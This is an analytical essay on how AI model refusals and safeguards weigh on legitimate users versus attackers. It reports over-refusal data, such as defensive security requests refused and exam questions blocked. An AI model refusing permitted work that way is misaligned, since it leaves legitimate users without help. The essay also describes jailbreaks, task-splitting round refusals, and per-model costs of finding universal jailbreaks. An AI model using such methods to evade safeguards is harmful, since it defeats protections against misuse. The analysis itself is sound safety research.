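# Model refusals, task decomposition and the relative cost of harmful and legitimate use

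## What does it mean for refusals to cost harmful users more than legitimate ones?

A large language model is a computer system that answers written requests with text or code. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their strongest models on their own machines and receive customers' requests over the internet, so they can limit what the models help with. The best-known limit is the refusal, in which a model declines all or part of a request. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with, for example, making a weapon or breaking into a computer network.

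Refusals can raise the cost of misuse, whether in money, effort or the risk of getting caught, but they cannot make misuse impossible. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that probably no one can make a model fully resistant to attempts to get around its safeguards. Refusals also raise the cost of legitimate work, because a model that is wary of questions about poisons will sometimes refuse a nurse. Their value therefore depends on how much more they add to the cost of a harmful task than to the cost of a legitimate one. People who want refused help may be able to shrink that difference by dividing a harmful task into requests that each look harmless.

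### How a developer guards a model

Refusals are one kind of safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, defines misuse safeguards in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* as technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of an AI system. Here, the term also includes checks on who the user is, since these limit misuse too.

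Refusals come from training. The developer shows the model examples of good answers to risky requests, then has it answer many more requests and rewards the better answers, which is called reinforcement learning. OpenAI used to reward its models according to whether they had correctly refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method it used instead for GPT-5. A grading model scores each answer for safety and for helpfulness, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. If a detailed answer to a delicate chemistry question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, its reward is 0.18. An answer that explains only the general principle might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the general answer. In OpenAI's controlled comparison,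 the new method made answers to ambiguous requests safer and kept safety about level on openly malicious ones. It also made the safe answers more helpful, which matters for legitimate users because a partial answer usually hinders them less than a refusal does.

Developers also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the traffic and block what looks dangerous. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with two of them. One checks each request before it reaches the model, and the other checks the request and answer together before the answer is sent. A blocked request can instead go to a less capable model, as happens when a classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic sets these classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful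 ones get through, and calls these blocked harmless requests a "safety margin".

Other measures apply to the account rather than the request. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer checks identities, suspends accounts that keep making suspicious requests, then warns and bans their owners, and reports the worst cases to the police. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a milder step, in which the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Developers can also loosen the rules for users who have proved who they are or what work they do, which is known as verified access. Anthropic did something similar when it gave a few trusted security partners Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards.

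### Dual-use requests

Many harmful requests don't look harmful, so even a good classifier can't stop them all without also blocking some legitimate ones. A dual-use request could serve a harmful or a legitimate purpose, and nothing in its text shows which. For example, a company's security staff and attackers both look for holes in its software. In biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

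For its cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The high-risk dual-use group includes much of the daily work of professional security testers. According to Anthropic, this work differs from criminal activity in who is doing it and under what authorisation. A classifier that sees only the text cannot determine either. Anthropic therefore planned to block this whole group on Fable 5 until it had better ways to restrict access to people it could trust.

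Even when the wording does reveal something about intent, models respond to it unevenly. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests this by keeping a task fixed and varying the apparent intent of the person asking. Ideally, a model would help fully with the benign version, give limited help with the ambiguous one and refuse the malicious one. Models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across versions of the same task, and some changed their behaviour after minor rewording.

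When a model refuses a dual-use request, the refusal initially affects legitimate and harmful users in the same way. The difference in how much it hinders them has to come from what each can do next. A hospital pharmacist can show credentials, or accept a general answer and look up the rest. Someone with a harmful aim has to find a way around the refusal.

### Three ways round a refusal

The most direct way around a refusal is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it is trained to refuse. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only behaviour within the safety margin, from narrow ones, which unlock one harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more strictly, as an automatic or trivially easy way to change any question so that the guarded model answers it as fully as an unguarded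 model would.

In splitting, which researchers call decomposition, the user divides a task into smaller requests, gets each one answered separately and combines the answers elsewhere. If a model refused to plan surprise parties, a user could ask for restaurants with a private room, then for a cake recipe for twenty, then for a polite way to invite colleagues to dinner on a Thursday. Ordinary hosts make requests like these every day, and the plan for the surprise party exists only in the user's notes. The model has not malfunctioned, because it should answer such requests.

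A user can also switch from the guarded model to an unrestricted one, which does not refuse. This is usually a weaker model whose developer published its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and whose refusals someone has since removed. Anderljung and Hazell note in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that open release makes it harder to stop users from removing safeguards, and that a developer cannot undo a release once people have copies. The user can also do the work without AI.

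### What counts as a cost

Users pay for these routes, and for refusals, in several currencies.

- Money goes on subscriptions, charges per request, replacement accounts and rented computers for anyone who runs a model privately.
- Time goes on rewording requests, waiting out a suspension, or checking what a weaker model has produced.
- Skill can be scarce where money is not. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic separates two kinds: expertise in hacking, which the model's output may replace, and expertise in handling language models, which the jailbreak may demand.
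- Quality suffers when a legitimate user gets the weaker model's answer, and equally when an attacker gets output that is wrong half the time and needs an expert to sort it.
- The risk of getting caught falls mostly on harmful users, although a legitimate user can lose an account by mistake. A person running an unrestricted model on a private computer has no provider watching.

Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of safeguards in time. They suppose that a user of an unguarded model gets through Q requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r), the total time spent evading them to get r requests answered. The user then has the same chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days as after r/Q days without safeguards. If a project needs 100 requests at ten a day, and evasion takes 30 days in total, the project takes 40 days instead of ten. They measure E(r) by paying a red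 team, people hired to attack the safeguards, to get a set of harmful requests answered. They convert bans into added time in the same way, with a separate test of how long it takes to regain access.

Putting all five currencies into dollars takes some judgement. Poor quality is the easiest to convert because it shows up as failed attempts. A route that costs $50 a try and works one time in four costs $200 per finished task on average. Skill and fear are harder to price, and they vary with the person. Bruce Schneier observed in *Attack Trees* (1999), an article on computer security, that organised criminals may be willing to risk jail, while bored graduate students mostly will not consider bribery or blackmail. An expert and a beginner face different costs under the same safeguards, so any figure for the cost of misuse applies only to a particular kind of attacker.

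### The trade-off between misuse and use

Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell (2023) argue in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. They call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose that decision-makers judge it by multiplying two ratios.

The Value Ratio compares the harm of misuse with the value of legitimate use. It is the number of misuses divided by the number of legitimate uses, multiplied by the average harm of a misuse divided by the average value of a legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio compares how much the restriction affects misuse and legitimate use. It has two parts. The first is the share of misuses the restriction catches divided by the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake. The second is the effect on a misuse it catches divided by the effect on a legitimate use it catches. The paper's prose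 inverts this ratio, but its equation puts misuse on top, so that a higher figure means better targeting, which matches how the paper uses the term elsewhere.

In an invented case, there is one misuse for every 10,000 uses, and the average misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as the average use does good. The Value Ratio is therefore 0.1. A filter catches half of the misuses and 1% of the uses, and it reduces the harm of caught misuses and the value of caught uses by the same proportion. Its Targetedness Ratio is therefore 50. The product of the two ratios is 5, so the harm the filter prevents is five times the value it destroys.

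Limits on what an AI system will do tend to be poorly targeted because they act so early. A rule against any text about violence, for example, also stops people from discussing a crime novel. For this reason, Anderljung and Hazell prefer to limit the harm after a misuse, or punish the misuse, where that works. They accept blunt restrictions when the possible harm is severe enough to outweigh what legitimate users lose, especially when later measures would come too late or do too little. Their example is chemical weapons, which have many possible targets and cause grave harm that is difficult to limit afterwards. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), the journal version of the argument, keeps this position and adds the screening of synthetic DNA orders as a parallel from outside AI.

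Anthropic applied this argument when it launched Fable 5. It blocked almost all biology requests, knowing that most of the people affected would be harmless, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. Two months later Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut such switches in biology by about 85% in its own tests. The company says the new version still generally flags harmful and dual-use research requests. If so, much of the early burden on legitimate users came from releasing the model before a more precise classifier was ready. Anthropic gave that reason itself, adding that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

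### The cost ratio

One term in Anderljung and Hazell's equation hides a difficulty. The effect of a restriction on a misuse that it catches depends on what the person does afterwards, and a filter that stops half of all harmful requests achieves little if the people it stops finish the job with another model the same afternoon. The cost ratio keeps track of this. It is a bookkeeping device for the sections that follow, not an established statistic, and it has the form

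cost ratio = (H₁ / H₀) ÷ (L₁ / L₀)

where H is the cost of completing a harmful task and L the cost of completing a comparable legitimate one, with safeguards (1) and without them (0). A ratio of 1 means that safeguards burden both sides in the same proportion. "Comparable" needs some care. The right companion for a harmful task in microbiology is honest work in microbiology. Set against the average customer, who never asks about microbes, even a ban on the entire subject would look almost free.

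The cost of refusals is also calculated differently for legitimate users and attackers. Legitimate users have some fraction of their requests refused, so their cost is an average over all their tasks. Attackers can choose their route, so their cost is that of the cheapest one. Schneier represents the ways of attacking a system as a branching tree. Where the attacker has alternatives, the cost is that of the cheapest one, and where an attack needs several steps together, the cost is their sum. The cost of splitting a harmful task is therefore the total for planning the fragments, getting each one answered and combining the answers. An attacker would choose splitting only if that total were lower than the cost of every other route. In Schneier's example, thieves can open a safe for $20,000 by bribing an employee who knows the combination. If the owner raises the employee's pay until a bribe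 would cost $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the thieves can hire thugs to threaten somebody for that amount instead.

Suppose that a harmful task and a comparable legitimate one each cost $100 without safeguards. With safeguards, the model refuses 5% of legitimate tasks, and each refusal costs the user $40 in delay and extra work. The average legitimate task then costs $100 + 0.05 × $40 = $102. (The figures are invented, though Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.) The attacker can jailbreak the guarded model for $900, split the task for $300, use an unrestricted model for $250, or work without AI for more than $900.

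| | At first | After unrestricted models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | $900 | $900 |
| Splitting | $300 | $300 |
| Unrestricted model | $250 | $110 |
| Attacker pays | $250 | $110 |
| Legitimate user pays | $102 | $102 |
| Cost ratio | 2.5 / 1.02 ≈ 2.45 | 1.1 / 1.02 ≈ 1.08 |

The $900 does not affect the result. Even if the developer made jailbreaks ten times as hard and splitting impossible, the attacker would still pay $250. The cheapest way to do the harmful task without the guarded model is the attacker's outside option, and refusals cannot raise the cost of misuse above it. When the price of that option falls to $110, the ratio drops to about 1.08, even though the safeguards have not changed. Weak safeguards do matter when they make misusing the guarded model cheaper than the outside option. If splitting had cost $120 when the outside option cost $250, the ratio would have been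 about 1.18.

Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks uses the same idea, counting only what an attacker gains beyond tools already available. Its example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but the same output scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after it learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested weaker models, its own and other companies', and reported that many of them could find the same flaws and that every one it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest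 in that result, but if it is right, attackers could have done those particular tasks almost as easily without Fable 5. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. For the flaws in the report, the classifier therefore probably lowered the cost ratio, because it hindered legitimate programmers while attackers could use other models. Any justification for it has to be that it also protects against misuse on related tasks that weaker models cannot do.

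Outside options also tend to become easier to access. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner treats the gap between the leading models and those anyone can obtain as a limited period in which society can prepare its defences.

### Why a ratio above 1 is not enough

The cost ratio compares one harmful task with one legitimate task, but there are far more legitimate tasks. In the example's most favourable case, safeguards add $150 to the cost of the attacker's task and $2 to the cost of the legitimate user's. If there are 100,000 legitimate tasks for every harmful one, legitimate users together pay $200,000 to add $150 to one attacker's costs. That would be well worth paying to prevent an epidemic but not to prevent junk mail, and only if the extra $150 deters some attackers.

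Whether an added cost deters attackers depends on how much they are prepared to spend, in time as well as money. Clymer and colleagues ask experts what share of would-be attackers would spend two weeks, two months or a year on a project, and combine this distribution with the delay that safeguards cause. Their typical novice has up to $30,000 available. An extra $150 will not deter such a person from a single attack planned over months. But a swindler who needs new help for each of a thousand victims pays it a thousand times, and the fraud may no longer make money.

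A low ratio does not make a safeguard unjustified either. The biology blocks at the launch of Fable 5 severely restricted legitimate biologists, but by Anderljung and Hazell's reasoning they could still have been justified because the possible harm was so large. That reasoning assumes that the restriction reduces misuse, which it can fail to do if malicious users can get the same help elsewhere, however severe the harm would be. Anthropic therefore defended the blocks on the grounds that its assessments indicated Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities that were not available anywhere else.

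## What do refusals cost legitimate users?

How much refusals set back legitimate users depends on how often a model refuses and how much each refusal disrupts their work. Researchers have measured refusal rates for a few kinds of work. They know much less about the disruption, because it depends on what the user does next. Some users reword the request and have an answer a minute later. Others settle for a vaguer answer, move to another model, do the work by hand or drop it. Users can also lose out without a refusal, when safety training makes an answer less detailed.

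### Refusals of defensive security work

Computer security is a good place to look for over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, because defenders have to discuss attacks to stop them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender in a sanctioned contest, so every refusal affected a legitimate user.

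The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. Refusal rates were highest for system hardening (closing off weak points in a computer's settings), at 43.8%, and for analysing malicious software, at 34.3%. The models refused 22.7% of requests to assess vulnerabilities and 18.9% of those about responding to an incident. They refused no requests about reading system logs, a defensive task that shares little vocabulary with attacks.

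These rates are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases, including warnings that something could be misused, so a full answer with a warning attached could count as a refusal. When three of them labelled 200 answers by hand, they found refusals in 35%, where the phrase search had found them in 50%. If the search overcounts by that proportion throughout, the true overall rate is between 8% and 9%. (That correction is rough. The 200 answers can't be typical of the whole set, in which the search flagged only 12.2%.)

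The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", which is 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. The two groups were different requests, and those with attack words may have asked for riskier things, although the paper calls the groups semantically equivalent. The published rates also imply that only about 5% of requests contained one of these words, so the words can't explain the almost nine in ten refusals that were of other requests.

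Campbell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training a program to predict refusals. Given only whether a request contained attack words or a claim of authorisation, the program scored 0.572, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning, it scored 0.827. Refusals seem to depend on how closely a request resembles harmful ones, and defenders' requests often resemble them.

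### Why honest context can backfire

Telling the model that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests that carried some sign of authorisation, such as a statement that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed those signs and kept the technical request, the rate fell to 13.7%. However, they describe rewriting requests that models had already refused. A model's answers vary between attempts, so some of those requests would probably have been accepted unchanged on a second try. The most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both attack words and a sign of authorisation, is based on only about ten requests, judging by the other published rates. The evidence that signs of authorisation didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made refusals more likely.

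There is still a good reason why honest context might count against a user. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, and that models may have learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks, since attackers make them too. Anyone can claim to be authorised, so the claim's value as evidence depends on whether it tends to come from legitimate users or attackers.

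Suppose that 1,000 people ask about a piece of malicious software and that ten of them are attackers. Six of the attackers say they are authorised, because they expect to be refused otherwise, but only 99 of the 990 defenders do. Of the 105 people who claim authorisation, nearly 6% are then attackers, compared with 1% of the whole group. Treating the claim with extra suspicion is statistically sound here, but 99 of the 105 people who make it are honest. The real competitors also rarely mentioned authorisation, and only about one request in eighteen carried a sign of it.

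Campbell (2026) reports in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a defender described damage already under way, but this effect disappeared when the request also contained attack words or a claim of authorisation.

### What current models block

Those three models are old, and developers have since put classifiers in front of their strongest models. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test from June 2026, gave 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Claude Fable 5. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

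| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, and Anthropic replaced the biology classifier in August. But the test shows that a biology student could have had nearly every question blocked even though Anthropic's average at launch was under 5% of sessions.

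Anthropic has since reported improvements, mostly as changes rather than rates. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September 2026 announcement of the next version, it tells users of its coding tool to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. It doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't calculate how many remain. Part of the reduction comes from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in software. The model still passes several kinds of work to the weaker Opus models, including penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). In the system card, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic says the classifiers are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. It chose a wider safety margin because the newer model is more capable.

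Like their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them gives the best measurement of how much the safeguards hinder legitimate work. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 completed 60.9% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, and Fable 5.1 completed 55.8%. Fable's tighter safeguards therefore reduced the number of tasks completed by about a twelfth, even though a weaker Claude model took over the tasks they blocked. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a smaller gap on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, with Mythos 5.2 scoring 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scoring 74.6%. Benchmarks contain a broad mix of work, though, and the safeguards would block a much larger share of a professional penetration tester's tasks.

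Users can only respond to a limit if they know about it. At launch, Fable 5 limited its help with developing advanced language models, and users received no notice when it did. Anthropic estimated that this affected roughly 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later apologised and made the limits visible, warning that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### Worse answers without a refusal

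A user who gets a thin answer can't compare it with the one that the model would have given without safety training. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, made that comparison for four models with downloadable weights. They made a copy of each model with its refusals removed, then put the same questions to both versions in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The questions sound dangerous but are harmless. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which of the two answers was more helpful. The safety cost in a language L is the share of comparisons that the copy wins:

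Cost(L) = P(the copy's answer beats the original's, in language L)

The extra burden on speakers of that language is Cost(L) − Cost(English).

For Google's Gemma-3, the cost averaged 19.3 percentage points higher in the other five languages than in English, and for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 it averaged 10.9 points higher. The difference was negligible for Meta's Llama-3.3 (0.6 points), and for Alibaba's Qwen3 the cost was 10.3 points lower. The abstract's claim that the cost is consistently higher for non-English speakers is therefore true of only two of the four models. Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's result to safety training that often fails to take effect outside English, which would mean fewer refusals for attackers as well as legitimate users.

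Refusals explain most of the pattern on the hardest of the three question sets. On the other two, the gap in refusals between the original and the copy was usually close to the gap in English, but the loss still differed between languages. When both versions answered, the judge's preferences depended mainly on which answer had more usable steps and covered more of the subject, so counting refusals would miss this loss.

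Some of the gap has other causes. On ordinary, harmless-sounding questions, Qwen2.5's gap disappeared but Gemma-3's was still 6.2 points, so about a third of Gemma-3's gap may be unrelated to safety. Comparing only answers of similar length reduced the gaps to 13.3 points for Gemma-3 and 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

The main experiment also can't establish everything that the name "safety cost" implies. In a check on three of the models, the judge gave the originals a win rate against the copies of 68% in English and 56% in Korean. Korean speakers did worse than English speakers, but the comparison doesn't show that either group was worse off overall with the originals.

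A cleaner experiment did find a loss in English. Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of a small Qwen3 model on the same data, except for a quarter that consisted of safety training for one version and ordinary tasks for the other. A judge preferred the version without safety training in 57.9% of English comparisons, but in only 41.6% of those in other languages.

### What happens after a refusal

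The easiest response to a refusal is to reword the request. Campbell and colleagues showed that this sometimes works, but not how long defenders take to find wording that does. They argue, but did not test, that defenders don't have time to reword requests during an attack, and that an automated agent may report a job complete even though it failed at a refused step. In their methods section, they mention comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they don't report the result. That comparison would have been the most direct test of whether refusals hurt the defenders.

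Users lose more by switching to another model when that model is much weaker. In August 2026, Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and it told scientists joining its new subscription plan that those in biology and chemistry would have to stay with Opus models. Scores on the benchmark of scientific research tasks give only a rough indication of how much these scientists lose. Fable 5.1 completed 52.6% of the tasks in September and Opus 5 completed 29.0%, but the benchmark isn't confined to biology, and a later Opus model has narrowed the gap.

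The evidence about the time people lose switching to alternatives, and the work they abandon, is testimony. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, wrote in August 2026 that after every refusal, an analyst has to go back to doing the work by hand. Its main example is Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, its usual commercial model refused the request. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and the switch delayed its response to the break-in.

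Cisco Talos doesn't say how long the delay was or how often such incidents happen, but it points out that Hugging Face's business is running downloadable models, and that most organisations could not have switched so quickly. Preparing for refusals also takes time and work. Hardware for running a private model can take months to obtain, and a team that sends refused requests to a second model has two systems to maintain.

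The lack of figures for time matters because the same refusal rate can add very different amounts of work. Suppose that analysing a malicious file takes 15 minutes with a model and two hours by hand, and that the model refuses 34.3% of such requests, as in the competition. If five minutes of rewording always gets an answer, the average job takes about 17 minutes, or 1.1 times as long as it would without refusals. If every refusal means doing the job by hand, the average is 51 minutes, or 3.4 times as long. If the same safeguards doubled an attacker's costs, the cost ratio would be about 1.8 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, where the safeguards would hinder defenders more than attackers.

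### Verified access as a remedy

A claim typed into a request costs nothing to fake, whereas a checked identity costs something. Verified access therefore moves the question of who is asking from the conversation to the account. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, sets out how this could work:

1. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk. They divide broad topics into parts, so that a dangerous part does not close off the whole topic.
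2. The developer chooses a check for each category. In the paper's biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, some laboratory protocols need an identity check, and the riskiest knowledge needs a biosafety certificate.
3. As the model writes an answer, the system works out which category the answer belongs to.
4. The system looks up the user's credentials. If they are missing, it can refuse and name the check that would unlock the answer. In doubtful cases it can answer but log the exchange for review.

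The third step is the hardest technically. Training a separate model for each level of access would be impractical. Wybitul also proposes concentrating the sensitive knowledge in separate modules of a single model, so that blocking a module would block the knowledge in it, but this is still theoretical. That leaves classifiers like those already in use, which can miss things when they are much less capable than the model they monitor.

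Wybitul argues that users whose requests the model already refuses can only benefit from the scheme, because it gives them another option. This holds as long as developers don't use the scheme to justify refusing more by default. For dual-use requests that models currently answer, a check adds a burden, which is meant to make it harder to split a harmful task across requests. Even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would, by the paper's estimate, affect only 0.85% of queries, though most of the burden would fall on the few people who study or work with pathogens.

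### How the programmes work now

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes of this kind for security work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, each with looser safeguards than the last.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
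| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of professional standing | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access has to document its employer's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. It also needs certified staff, published work or a redacted report of an earlier test. A company that wants to use its access on behalf of customers has to apply again for each service. Anthropic warns that its safeguards will still block some permitted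 work after approval.

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added levels for people who could prove more about their work, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported. By June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* offered verified defenders more precise safeguards on its general model, GPT-5.5. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for specialised work such as penetration testing and required stronger checks. Customers could use their access only on systems they owned or had permission to test, and could not extend it to their own customers.

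Programmes for biologists are newer or narrower. By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, but it offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. By November, life scientists could apply, and Anthropic described Mythos 5.2 as available to vetted organisations. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. The programme is open only to select institutions with service agreements with the company.

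### What verification costs, and who gets through

A two-day wait for access is a minor inconvenience for someone who will use it for years, but a company that discovers an intruder before it has applied would have to respond without that access for the first two days.

Users also give up some privacy. Anthropic requires everyone in its security programme to let it retain their data, except organisations that already have an exemption. It keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. Approval by OpenAI does not exempt a customer from data retention. A security team's retained data may include details of its employer's weaknesses. Wybitul warns that any system linking real names to requests creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Companies may also take on legal risk. Under OpenAI's enterprise terms, customers other than some government bodies must cover third-party claims that arise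 when the access is used in breach of the rules, and the usual limits on their liability do not apply.

People without an institution behind them have fewer options. A freelance penetration tester can apply to Anthropic only for Defense Access, which does not cover penetration testing. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* could also exclude honest defenders because of the country they work in. The October 2026 version's reasons for turning an organisation down include the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them.

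Automated checks can also go wrong. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing the identity check but still being unable to join as an individual. Support staff reportedly could not escalate the case. The researcher had joined Anthropic's programme immediately, through a job at a large company or otherwise. This is one unconfirmed account, and the fault may have been a bug.

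The opposite error is to admit an impostor. An identity check establishes who applicants are but not what they intend, and the description of their work comes partly from the applicants themselves. An attacker could also use a genuine professional's identity, recruit an employee of an approved company or take over its account. Anthropic's security requirements address account takeovers. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require a phishing-resistant login method and will no longer allow long-lived access keys. Anthropic may be able to catch an impostor later using retained data, but it may also flag honest users by mistake.

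The programme pages include no figures on how many impostors apply or succeed. Verified access adds a branch to Schneier's attack tree, in which the attacker must obtain a convincing identity and risk leaving a name on file. If that burden is smaller than the burden of every other route, the programme makes misuse easier. Anthropic can increase it by asking for stronger evidence, but each new requirement also shuts out some honest applicants.

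## How much do safeguards raise the cost of getting refused help directly?

People who can't pass an identity check, or don't want their name on file, can try to jailbreak the guarded model to get the whole refused answer. Researchers measure how hard this is by having experts attack the safeguards and recording how much time or money the attacks take. The experts usually look for universal jailbreaks, because an attacker who finds one doesn't have to start again with every question.

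### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and over seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Still, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

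The two times measure different kinds of work, though. Finding and applying an already public weakness took 10 minutes, while developing a new attack took seven hours. Whoever discovered the public weakness may also have spent hours on it, so the comparison doesn't show that new attacks became 40 times harder to develop. It does suggest that reusing an old attack no longer worked on the better-defended model. The institute expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

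Protection also varies with the kind of misuse. Davies (2025), who leads the UK AI Security Institute's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. Some filters cover only one subject. The institute says subjects with few harmless applications may be easier to defend without hindering legitimate users. It attributes the differences between companies mostly to how much they invest in their defences.

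The UK AI Security Institute has kept finding universal jailbreaks in 2026. In February, it announced an automated method that generates them against the best-defended systems. The institute later developed one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks with many steps, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI updated its safeguards in response, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours, apparently for the same test.

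According to OpenAI documentation cited by the security vendor Penligent, the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it was told about, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

Six or seven hours of expert work cost $600 to $700 at an assumed $100 an hour, far less than the $30,000 available to the typical novice in Clymer and colleagues' example. But the novice can't do the work that quickly and would have to find an expert willing to help.

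### The price at different companies

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost in dollars. The team built 1,500 attacks, mostly from publicly known components, and tried them on each company's model. They combined the components at random for 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, four involving weapons and one involving cyberattacks.

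| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%.

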